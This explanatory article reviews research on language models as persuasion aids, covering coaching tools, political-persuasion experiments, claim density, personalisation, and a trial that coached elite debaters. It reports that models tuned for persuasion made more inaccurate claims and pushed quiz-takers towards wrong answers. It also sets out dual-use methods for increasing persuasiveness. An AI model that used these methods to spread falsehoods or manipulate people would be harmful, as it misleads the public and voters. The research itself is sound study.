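# Language models as persuasion coaches: can AI help people change others' beliefs, and what are the risks for elections and propaganda?

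## What is an AI persuasion coach, and how would one know that it works?

A persuasion coach is an AI system that helps one person change another person's mind. Today it is usually a language model, an AI system trained on text that can write and hold a conversation, and a general-purpose chatbot is sufficient. Suppose a woman's father refuses the flu vaccine. She tells the chatbot that he felt ill after a vaccination years ago, distrusts his doctor and hates being lectured. She pastes in their last exchange of messages and asks what to say to him on Sunday. The model might explain what doctors know about side effects, write a text message for her, offer to play her father so that she can practise, or suggest that she begin by asking about his bad experience. She then talks to her father herself, and the coach never addresses him. In this example, she is the persuader and he is the persuadee.

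Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, described an AI persuasion coach in *Persuasion Tools*, a 2020 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that he labelled as speculation. The essay lists several tools that might shift beliefs on a large scale, including software that tests and targets propaganda, feeds that select what people read, and chatbots that persuade people directly. The "Coach" is a cross between these three. Users give it the conversation history and everything they know about the target, and it advises them on how to persuade the target of whatever the user has in mind.

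Kokotajlo thought that coaches might work before good chatbots did. A model too stupid to hold a decent conversation could still predict how the target would react and suggest things to say, and a human user could discard the bad suggestions. He also thought persuasion could improve a lot. In his view, some strategies work only in one exact version and on one type of person. No human persuader gets enough attempts to find that version, but a system with records of millions of conversations might. In his example, which used made-up figures, a sequence of conversational moves gets half of the targets to go along with an argument, against a baseline of 10%. He thought much smaller gains would matter too, and called a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed "a big deal". He expected progress to be gradual, with people's defences improving at the same time.

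### Four kinds of help

In practice a coach can help before the conversation, after it, or while it is going on.

In rehearsal, the model plays the person to be persuaded and the user practises. CommCoach, the system in *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025), lets a manager chat with a simulated employee while a second AI agent comments in a side pane. The manager can question a comment, or retry a message and see how the conversation would have gone. Medical training has long used actors for this, with some success, but actors cost money and are not always available. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper on community health workers in rural India, presents language models as an attractive alternative because they could provide consistent role-play cheaply.

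Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, built a coaching tool that let competitive debaters review their past attempts at persuasion in unusual detail. Debaters could reread their earlier conversations, see how far each one had moved the other person's opinion, and see what the AI would have said at any point in the transcript. They could also rehearse by practising against the AI.

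Drafting is the most familiar kind of coaching. The model writes the message and the persuader sends it, with or without edits. With live suggestions, the model follows a conversation and proposes the persuader's next reply. This kind comes closest to what Kokotajlo had in mind.

Evidence that one of these kinds of coaching works does not automatically apply to the others. Rehearsal works only if it changes what the daughter can do unaided at the lunch table, where a drafted paragraph is of little use. Drafting and live suggestions are better suited to text conversations. If a persuader forwards every suggestion unread, they contribute little beyond a name and a phone number, and the result is close to direct AI persuasion, in which an AI system itself talks or writes to the person whose view is to change.

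### Why use a coach at all?

Kokotajlo's first reason is out of date. Language models now converse well enough to persuade people by themselves, so nobody needs a coach to make up for a poor chatbot. A better reason comes from an argument that Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, made in 2021 in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Barnes argued that persuasion is limited by a shortage of personal interaction time. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than campaigns do, though good data are hard to get, and no campaign can give every voter a charismatic friend. AI companions, tutors and assistants could spend that time with people, and so might have a very large effect on opinion even if they argue no better than a person does.

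A coach hardly relieves that shortage. The daughter must still give up her Sunday, and her Saturday too if she rehearses first. But a coach can help a trusted person make better use of time they were going to spend anyway with someone who might never discuss vaccines with a chatbot. How much this helps is an open question. Hackenburg and colleagues paired strangers with strangers, and they caution that the advantage they found for AI may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

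Barnes also doubted that people are easy to sway. She argued that humans evolved under pressure both to manipulate others and to resist manipulation, so an untrusted party should have few easy ways to sway them in a short conversation. She thought the political evidence was consistent with this. Canvassing in the United States appeared to have small effects, if any, and only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning from one major party to the other between 2011 and 2017. The propaganda studies she looked at mostly found small effects, such as one or two percentage points of vote share, although people's exposure was also small, often minutes of television a week.

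The evolutionary argument is weaker against coaches than against chatbots, because it concerns untrusted parties and the father presumably trusts his daughter. The party figures are harder to answer. Many of those Americans must have had friends or relatives who supported the other party and had six years to persuade them, yet very few switched. Kokotajlo and Barnes both went on to make forecasts about ideologies and truth, but those forecasts depend on whether the AI's help changes anyone's mind.

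### Measuring a change of mind

Suppose the father gets vaccinated in October. His daughter will credit the coaching, but he might have gone anyway because a neighbour fell ill or his doctor rang. To measure persuasion, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the coaching.

Measuring people's beliefs before and after coaching is not enough to show that the coaching works. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), American students used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about flu vaccination, including common myths. The students talked to ChatGPT directly, and no coaching was involved. Their average attitude towards the vaccine rose from 5.84 to 6.18 on a seven-point scale. The study had no comparison group, so the rise may have come from the chat, from answering the same questions twice, or from guessing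 what the researchers hoped to see. Of the 217 students who opened the study, 149 completed it, and those who dropped out may well have been less impressed than those who stayed.

The usual remedy is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign paid participants to different messages or conversations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, each persuadee first rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the person either to a persuader or to a control conversation with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political subject. After two to ten turns, the persuadee rated the proposal again. Being in a study, answering twice and chatting for a while affect both groups, and randomisation makes the groups alike, on average, in other respects, such as stubbornness. The remaining difference in average opinion is therefore the persuasive effect.

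In this experiment, human persuaders drawn from a representative online sample, with no coaching and little incentive, had an effect of 4.7 percentage points on the 0–100 scale. This does not mean that 4.7% of people changed sides. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, ran from 3.3 to 6.1. Because the whole interval is above zero, chance is a poor explanation for the effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but if the interval is also wide, they may be just as compatible with a large one.

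A trial of a coach needs a further comparison, because a coached persuader who moves people might have moved them just as far alone. If a persuadee's shift is the rating after the conversation minus the rating before it, then:

**coach's effect = average shift achieved by coached persuaders − average shift achieved by uncoached persuaders**

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Conversation with | Average before | Average after | Shift |
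|---|---|---|---|
| a coached persuader | 40 | 49 | 9 |
| an uncoached persuader | 40 | 47 | 7 |
| nobody persuading (control) | 40 | 43 | 3 |

The coached persuaders have a persuasive effect of 9 − 3 = 6 points and the uncoached ones 7 − 3 = 4, so the coach's effect is 2 points. The control shift cancels out, since (9 − 3) − (7 − 3) = 9 − 7. Researchers could therefore estimate what the coach adds without a control conversation, but they could not tell whether either group persuaded anyone. The coach's maker could truthfully advertise this result as a 50% gain in persuasiveness, since 6 is 50% more than 4.

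*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasive messages that people drafted with and without a language model's help. Some participants wrote their own message, while others chose one of five that a model had written. Other people then read one of these messages or a neutral text. On a public smoking ban, the chosen messages moved readers 5.04 points further than the neutral text did, and the self-written ones 3.36 points further, a difference of 1.68 points. On an assault weapons ban, both kinds of message moved readers 2.35 points further, so the estimated benefit of the model's help was zero. Across the two experiments, the estimated benefit was 0.56 points, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to 2.06. The help may therefore have done slight harm, or it may have added two points to effects that were themselves only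 two to five points. The experiments used models from late 2022.

Trials of coaches have some problems of their own. Researchers should assign the coach at random too, because if persuaders choose whether to use it, the more motivated ones will, and the effect of their motivation will be mistaken for the coach's. Comparing the same people before and after coaching avoids that problem, but any improvement may come partly from the practice they have had by then. The trial of coached debaters, which found a gain too small to distinguish from zero, used this design. The number of persuaders matters as well as the number of conversations. If twenty coached persuaders hold fifty conversations each, the analysis can't treat these as a thousand independent tests, because each persuader brings the same talent to all fifty. A coach that makes people pushy may also drive the most sceptical persuadees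 to quit before the second rating, so the average for those who stay would overstate how well the coach works.

Kokotajlo's 30% is a relative gain, so its value depends on the starting point. If 10 in 100 reluctant relatives agree to a vaccination when the persuader has had no coaching, a 30% improvement raises that to 13, or one extra agreement for about every 33 coached conversations. From a base rate of 50%, the same relative gain would lead to 65%, or one extra agreement for about every seven conversations. At the 10% base rate, the daughter trying to persuade her father would hardly notice the difference, but a health service whose staff hold 100,000 such conversations would gain 3,000 agreements, which it seems fair to call "a big deal". The effect is also hard to detect, since by the standard formula a trial needs roughly 1,800 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of telling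 13% from 10%, and more if persuaders hold several each.

All of these figures measure how far people moved, but not how the persuader moved them. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which openly appeals to reason and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. They admit that the line blurs, for instance when a persuader picks only the convenient facts. A coach could earn the same score by having the daughter explain the risks of flu or by having her play on her father's fear of dying alone.

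### Confidence and ratings

Large trials are expensive, and one cheaper measure is the persuader's own confidence. Practice can make the daughter calmer and surer of her case, which is useful to her. But her confidence doesn't show whether she changed her father's mind, since he may have nodded along just to end the conversation.

The answers of the person being persuaded are better evidence, but they have limits. Barnes pointed out that people don't necessarily believe what they say they believe, and that opinions are easiest to collect right after the conversation, when they are the weakest evidence of lasting change. She calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions. Data on whether anyone later acts differently are much harder to get, though in the father's case the outcome that matters is whether the injection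 happens.

The other easy measure is a judge's opinion of the text, but judges have a discouraging record. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups. These professionals predicted the effects of 172 campaign messages no better than laypeople did, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), and neither group did much better than chance, as Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reported. But in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners forecast the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, and the forecasts were somewhat related to the results. Every group still overestimated the messages' effects.

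Members of the intended audience can also misjudge how persuasive a message is. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants rated several short messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested how four messages affected people's intentions to follow public health guidelines. All four worked better than no message, but across three studies none consistently worked better than a standard public health message.

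One reason may be that there is little for a judge to detect. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* concludes that the differences between versions of a message are small and vary a great deal from case to case, though it adds that this doesn't mean persuasive messages are ineffective. A coach that drafts or rewords messages is trying to produce such a difference. Also, even if the people who rate a message highly are the ones it persuades most, it doesn't follow that a message with a higher average rating is more persuasive. Generous raters may be easier to persuade, whichever message they read.

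To save money, a developer of coaching software might well use a language model to judge persuasiveness, but this would not solve the problem. Jones and Bergen cite a finding that models' judgements of persuasiveness correlate fairly well with human judgements, which have proved unreliable.

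## How persuasive are language models on their own, and why?

Few researchers have tested language models as persuasion coaches, but many have run large experiments in which a model does the persuading itself. These experiments show how much persuasive skill a model could offer as a coach and whether a person could use it, though they can't show that coaching works.

The broadest studies are three survey experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people in the UK talked about politics with one of 19 language models. The paper reports 76,977 participants because many people came back for further conversations and were counted again. The researchers gave the models positions to argue for on 707 issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The average persuasive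 effect was 9.4 percentage points, about twice the 4.7 that uncoached laypeople achieved in a later experiment.

A good part of this came from the conversation itself. People who read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved 6.9 points, and those who talked to it moved 3.6 points more.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models persuade better, but not by much. In the levers study, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers prepared for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models it was only 0.32 points, with a confidence interval from −1.18 to 1.85, probably because companies train their models further in different and undisclosed ways. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*,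 an experiment with 25,982 Americans and 24 models, tested written messages instead of conversations and also found that each further increase in size added less persuasiveness.

Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to produce text, seems to affect persuasiveness more than size does. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were probably the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues would expect a smaller gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

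The researchers also tried training models to persuade. Having a model imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. They had more success training a second model, on 56,283 conversations, to predict how far a reply would shift the persuadee. At every turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points to the 7.3 that two open models achieved without it, and it made a small model of a kind that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. For commercial models, which started from 9.8 points, it added only 0.63.

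This system is close to the one Kokotajlo imagined, but it had far fewer records to learn from and chose only between replies that a model had already generated, so its results may understate what is possible. Still, the gain is far smaller than the one in his made-up example.

The easiest way to make the models more persuasive was to change their instructions. The researchers randomly assigned the models to one of eight persuasion strategies. The effect was 8.34 points when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.60 points, or 27% more, when they were told to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Two strategies that psychologists have recommended did worse than the plain instruction. One was moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before offering any argument.

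A coach that tells the daughter to begin by asking about her father's bad experience is recommending something like deep canvassing. The result doesn't show that this is bad advice. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such strategies may work less well when an AI uses them, for instance because people find an AI less empathic. The father would presumably find his daughter's interest more convincing than an AI's.

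The researchers estimated that combining the best model, training, instructions and personal data would raise the effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start.

### Against skilled human persuaders

These effects matter little to a human persuader who could do as well without AI. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave the expert humans in their contest against AI good reasons to try hard. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to supply information. Nobody told the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

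The researchers recruited skilled persuaders as well as a representative sample of laypeople. To find the most talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people had 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them vote on the issues everyone would argue. In a separate study, they hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

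| Persuaders | Pay and bonuses | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation for results; prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; about 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation for results; prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
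| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was thus about 13 points. The lowest bound of the four confidence intervals for its lead was 3.1 points. Pooling the AI's results from several studies gives a lead over the debaters of 4.6 points, while using only the conversations from the debaters' own study gives 6.0 points.

Tournament winners were about 50% more persuasive than random laypeople, and debaters were more persuasive still, but no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's. The most persuasive person, a debater who had also received coaching, had an estimated effect 4.0 points below the AI's. These estimates are adjusted towards each person's group average, which could hide an exceptionally persuasive individual. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the usual statistical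 threshold, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

The AI was more persuasive than the human groups on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The rules favoured fast typists. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Canvassers might have done better if they could have pasted in prepared answers. They were also working outside their usual setting, persuading strangers they could not see or hear.

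### Does the number of claims explain it?

Speed is central to the researchers' explanation for the AI's lead. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Higher throughput, the amount of text produced in a given time, lets a persuader make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to count checkable claims and found about 37 per conversation from the AI, compared with about three from the debaters.

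A conversation's claim density, the number of checkable claims it contains, closely tracks how persuasive it is. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect. The fit was about as good among the human groups alone and among the AI models alone. When the researchers compared human and AI persuaders who made the same number of claims, the gap almost vanished, with humans 0.9 points less persuasive (confidence interval −3.0 to 1.1). On this account, AI persuades in the same way as a well-informed person but makes many more claims in the same fourteen minutes.

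The levers study found a similar pattern. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, it went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, the 34 extra claims would have put the AI about ten points ahead of the debaters, but its actual lead was roughly half that. Later claims therefore seem to add less than earlier ones.

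A close correlation between claim count and persuasion across groups doesn't prove that the claims cause the persuasion, because the groups differ in many other ways. The AI's replies are longer and faster than a debater's and may be better organised, and any of these differences could explain the correlation. Hackenburg and colleagues checked one of them, length, and found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. But no one randomly assigned persuaders to make 5, 15 or 35 claims. The levers study did randomly assign which model got the instruction to supply facts, so the instruction must have caused the extra persuasion, but it may have changed the tone and structure of the replies as well as the number of claims.

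The 89% figure describes differences between group averages, which leave out most of the variation between individuals, so it doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why a given person changes their mind. Within a single conversation, causation may even run the other way. A person who is curious about the subject asks more questions, which draws out more claims, and may have been more open to persuasion from the start.

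The most direct experimental evidence comes from an AI that the researchers held to human length and speed. Its claims fell to about 12 and its lead over the debaters disappeared. But length, speed and claims all fell together, so isolating the effect of claims would require an experiment that varies their number while keeping length and speed the same. When the analysis includes this slower AI, humans are 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI that makes equally many claims, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. This weakly suggests that claim density isn't the only factor.

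Even if the claims cause the persuasion, they could work in several ways, and a coach would need to know which. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, or that a persuader who makes many claims is more likely to include the one that matters to the listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item. If the father needs only one argument, a coach could help his daughter find it before lunch. If people are persuaded because the facts come too fast for them to object, she can hardly do the same at the table, and her father would probably feel lectured.

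### Persuasive and wrong

Claim density counts false claims as well as true ones. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web access check 466,769 claims, and tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When GPT-4o's March 2025 version was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the conversations that combined all the methods to maximize persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

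The evidence suggests that false claims do not persuade better than true ones. When researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive (the estimated change was −0.73 points, within the range of chance). This is a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More convincingly, among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive. Imitating successful conversations also made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, since a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones.

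Listeners don't seem to penalise the errors. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If false claims had not helped to persuade, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. The share of false claims in a conversation was also nearly unrelated to whether the listener felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims left people feeling they had learned a lot, just as true ones did.

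Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive* (2025), is optimistic about the levers study's findings. He argues that people respond to evidence and argument, as they should, and that the usual psychological tricks matter less. He compares the models to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for centuries. He concedes that persuading without regard to truth resembles what philosophers call bullshit, but he expects models that spread falsehoods to lose people's trust and therefore their power to persuade.

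This depends on people finding out that a claim was false. A listener who can't recognize a false statistic has no reason to trust the speaker less unless someone else corrects it. The daughter is in the same position when she reads her coach's suggestions. If she repeats a false claim and her father's doctor later contradicts it, her own credibility suffers.

### Confidence, and how it wears off

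Some evidence for Stafford's prediction comes from a setting where people could catch the persuader saying something false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader who was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they argued for.

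Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. The gap was small when the persuader argued for the right answer (88.6% for Claude, 85.1% for humans) and larger when it was the wrong one (45.7% against 35.4%). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a human did. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was clearly more persuasive than the earlier human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is less reliable because the humans and the AI came from different experiments.

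Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question, which would leave it about four points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek began seven points ahead and had lost its lead by the end. The human persuaders stayed about as persuasive throughout. The decline came mostly from questions where the AI argued for a wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently kept a correct answer against Claude's advice, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop after they had resisted a human, which suggests that the drop wasn't simply due to stubborn quiz takers.

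Liu and colleagues' quiz participants grew wary of false advice, while participants who discussed UK policy in Hackenburg and colleagues' study hardly noticed false claims. This may be because people often know the answer to a quiz question, so they can tell from a bad argument that the persuader is unreliable, but few know the figures on UK policy.

The quiz also suggested that confident wording helped the AI persuade. Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and persuaders who used them more were more successful. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, this wording accounted for 1.4 points of the roughly 8-point advantage. Longer messages may have contributed more, an estimated 4.8 points, but that estimate is compatible with zero, so the evidence for confident wording is stronger. These analyses were exploratory, and DeepSeek used such words even more than Claude did but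 persuaded less.

The contest with experts is evidence against confident wording as a general explanation, because the AI used fewer confident words than the humans did, and controlling for them didn't reduce its lead. The quiz result and this one may both be right. A trivia question leaves little room for argument, so a partner's certainty is one of the few clues available, while a discussion of public policy gives people reasons to weigh. The models also differ, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and most of the models in the contest with experts are newer.

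Outside information can damage an AI's credibility too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the person's own party made it 28% less effective at correcting the misconception. A coach could avoid this problem because the father never talks to the model. His opinion of AI companies matters only if he learns where his daughter got her arguments.

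### Does it help to know the listener?

A coach is most attractive if it can turn what the daughter knows about her father into better arguments. Studies of direct AI persuasion have found different results on how much this kind of personalisation helps.

The strongest evidence in favour comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 900 Americans each debated another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Compared with a human opponent without this information, GPT-4 with it raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent by 81%, though the confidence interval was wide (26% to 161%). Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which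 chance could explain. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it, but they had no extra time to work out how to use it.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with about 1,800 Americans, on immigration and on teachers' political views in schools. GPT-4 wrote a generic message, wrote a message tailored to the reader, or held a short conversation. The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found no significant difference between tailored and untailored messages from GPT-4.

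The levers study explains these null results because it was large enough to detect a smaller effect. It tested three ways of using personal data, including people's own written reasons for their views, and found an average gain of 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method gained more than a point in any experiment. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would have missed a gain this small.

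Salvi and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the others. They had only 150 debates of each kind, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was barely statistically significant. In small studies, such effects are often overestimates. The setting was also unusual because participants had to argue for a randomly assigned side, and most groups ended up more convinced of it. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right point may have mattered more than in the levers study, where a model could make two dozen points. For most purposes, the small effect estimated in the levers study is the better guide.

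The small benefit of personalization is also evidence against the idea that a machine could find the right words for each type of person. If people differed greatly in what persuades them, knowing who they are should help more than it does. Data collected beforehand may add little partly because a model learns about people from what they write during the conversation.

None of these experiments gave the AI the knowledge a daughter has about her father, such as which doctor he distrusts and what happened after his last vaccination. They also didn't test how persuasive such details are when someone close to the listener uses them. Argyle and colleagues suggest that background information may matter only between people, because using it creates a bond. If they are right, personal details could help a daughter coached by an AI more than they help a chatbot.

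## Does coaching by an AI make people more persuasive?

In the most direct test of a persuasion coach, Hackenburg and colleagues took elite debaters whom an AI had beaten, coached them with a tool built around that AI, and had them argue again with strangers about UK policy. The debaters knew nothing personal about their listeners. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have been useless or may have helped a fair amount. A gain at the top of the interval would be about 30% of the debaters' earlier effect of 8.3 points.

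### Coaching the debaters

Of the 56 debaters in the first contest, 43 came back for coaching. Each had already held about 20 conversations without learning how persuasive any of them had been. The coaching took two four-hour sessions, which the researchers monitored through a group chat. Debaters practised against the AI and compared its suggestions with their own scored transcripts. They could also read the instructions the researchers had given it. The debaters then argued the same issues again under the same incentives, and earned an average of £267 each in performance bonuses.

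The coached participants did change how they argued. Compared with their own earlier conversations, they wrote about 10 more words per message (a 19% increase) and made 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation (a 54% increase). But they had started from only about three claims, so they still made far fewer than the AI. The table also includes an AI that the researchers limited to human length and speed.

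| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | −4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| AI at full speed | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

(The first row covers all 56 debaters and the second only the 43 who returned, so the difference in words is smaller than the like-for-like 19%.)

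The debaters learned from the coaching to aim for more facts, but they didn't write any faster. They produced about 34 words a minute before coaching and about 32 afterwards, so their longer messages took more time to write.

A gain of about one point is roughly what the relationship between claims and persuasion would predict. Across the groups in these studies, each doubling of the number of claims goes with about the same increase in persuasion. Going from the uncoached debaters' 3 claims to the AI's 37 takes about 3.6 doublings, and the AI's lead was 6.0 points, so each doubling corresponds to about 1.7 points. The 54% increase in claims after coaching is about 0.6 of a doubling, or one point. This rough calculation assumes that the claims cause the persuasion. If it is right, coaching helped about as much as the extra claims would predict, but the trial was too small to detect the effect.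 It had roughly a thousand conversations before coaching and a thousand after, and the researchers would have needed between four and five times as many for an 80% chance of telling a one-point gain from zero.

The AI's lead fell by 1.9 points, from 6.0 to 4.1, although the debaters improved by only 1.0 point. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the first gap against the AI's conversations in the original contest and the second against its conversations in the coaching study, where the AI must have done about 0.9 points worse. That may be due to chance, or to differences in the people being persuaded or the AI models. It would be misleading to say that coaching closed a third of the gap, since nearly half of the reduction came from the AI's weaker performance.

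The larger estimate, that coaching was worth 1.9 points, assumes that the persuadees in the second study were harder for any persuader to move. The coached debaters would then have faced the same handicap as the AI, and the fall in the AI's score would measure it. The estimate also assumes that the AI itself was equally good in both studies. The two intervals for the AI's lead (4.6 to 7.4 and 2.5 to 5.7) overlap, so that lead may not have changed much.

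### Slowing the AI down

In the same study, the researchers tried to close the gap from the other side by making some of the AI's conversations as slow and brief as a debater's. Speed was easy to control, because software could hold back each reply for about 92 seconds. Length was harder, since the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, using the formula

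**new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)**

where E is the length they wanted on average, p is the share of the conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. They wanted 51 words. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The method got the AI's average down to 55.

The slowed AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the full-speed AI. On scales from 0 to 100, persuadees rated its arguments about 12 points weaker than the full-speed AI's and felt they had learned about 12 points less from it. They felt only 7 points less understood, and they found the slowed AI more human.

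This result helps explain why coaching had so little effect. The tool supplied things a debater can copy, such as the AI's strategy of leading with facts and particular facts and phrases, but nobody can learn to write 294 words in under a second. A coach that drafts messages or suggests replies could give a persuader that speed, but the ban on copying and pasting prevented this.

The limit may also matter less in spoken conversation. People speak at about 150 words a minute, over four times as fast as the debaters wrote. At lunch, the daughter would probably have more trouble remembering what the coach told her than saying it fast enough.

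People and AI may still differ in skills other than typing. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation, well over twice as many as the coached debaters. If each doubling of claims adds 1.7 points, the AI should have beaten them by more than two points, which is outside the interval. Perhaps the debaters chose or explained their claims better. Or perhaps the AI's instructions to supply information suit long replies and work badly in 50 words, in which case an AI with instructions written for short messages might have won.

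### Problems with the comparison

The researchers did not randomly assign any returning debaters to go without coaching, so part of the gain may come from practice. The debaters had already argued the same issues in the first contest and had spent another eight paid hours on the task. The 13 who did not return may also have been less keen or less able to improve. These problems would mostly make the coaching look more effective than it was, so the effect of the tool itself may be smaller than 1.0 point.

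The feedback was also hard to learn from. Judging by the width of the trial's confidence interval, the effect of a single conversation varied by something like 17 points around the average, because some people are much easier to persuade than others. Even an average over 20 conversations would typically be off from a debater's true effect by three or four points. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the typical difference in skill between persuaders of the same kind was only about 0.7 points. If a debater saw that a story had moved one person by 15 points and a statistic had moved another by 5, the difference was probably due to luck. The coach in Kokotajlo's essay would have learned from millions of conversations, which would average out much of this noise.

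The debaters were poor candidates for showing that a coach can help. They had an average of 8.9 years of competitive experience, and before coaching they were already 3.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople. A coach that closed half of that gap for a layperson would add 1.8 points, more than the debaters gained, but this is a guess, because the researchers did not test coaching on novices. Some of the gap also comes from selection, pay and preparation, which a coach can't supply.

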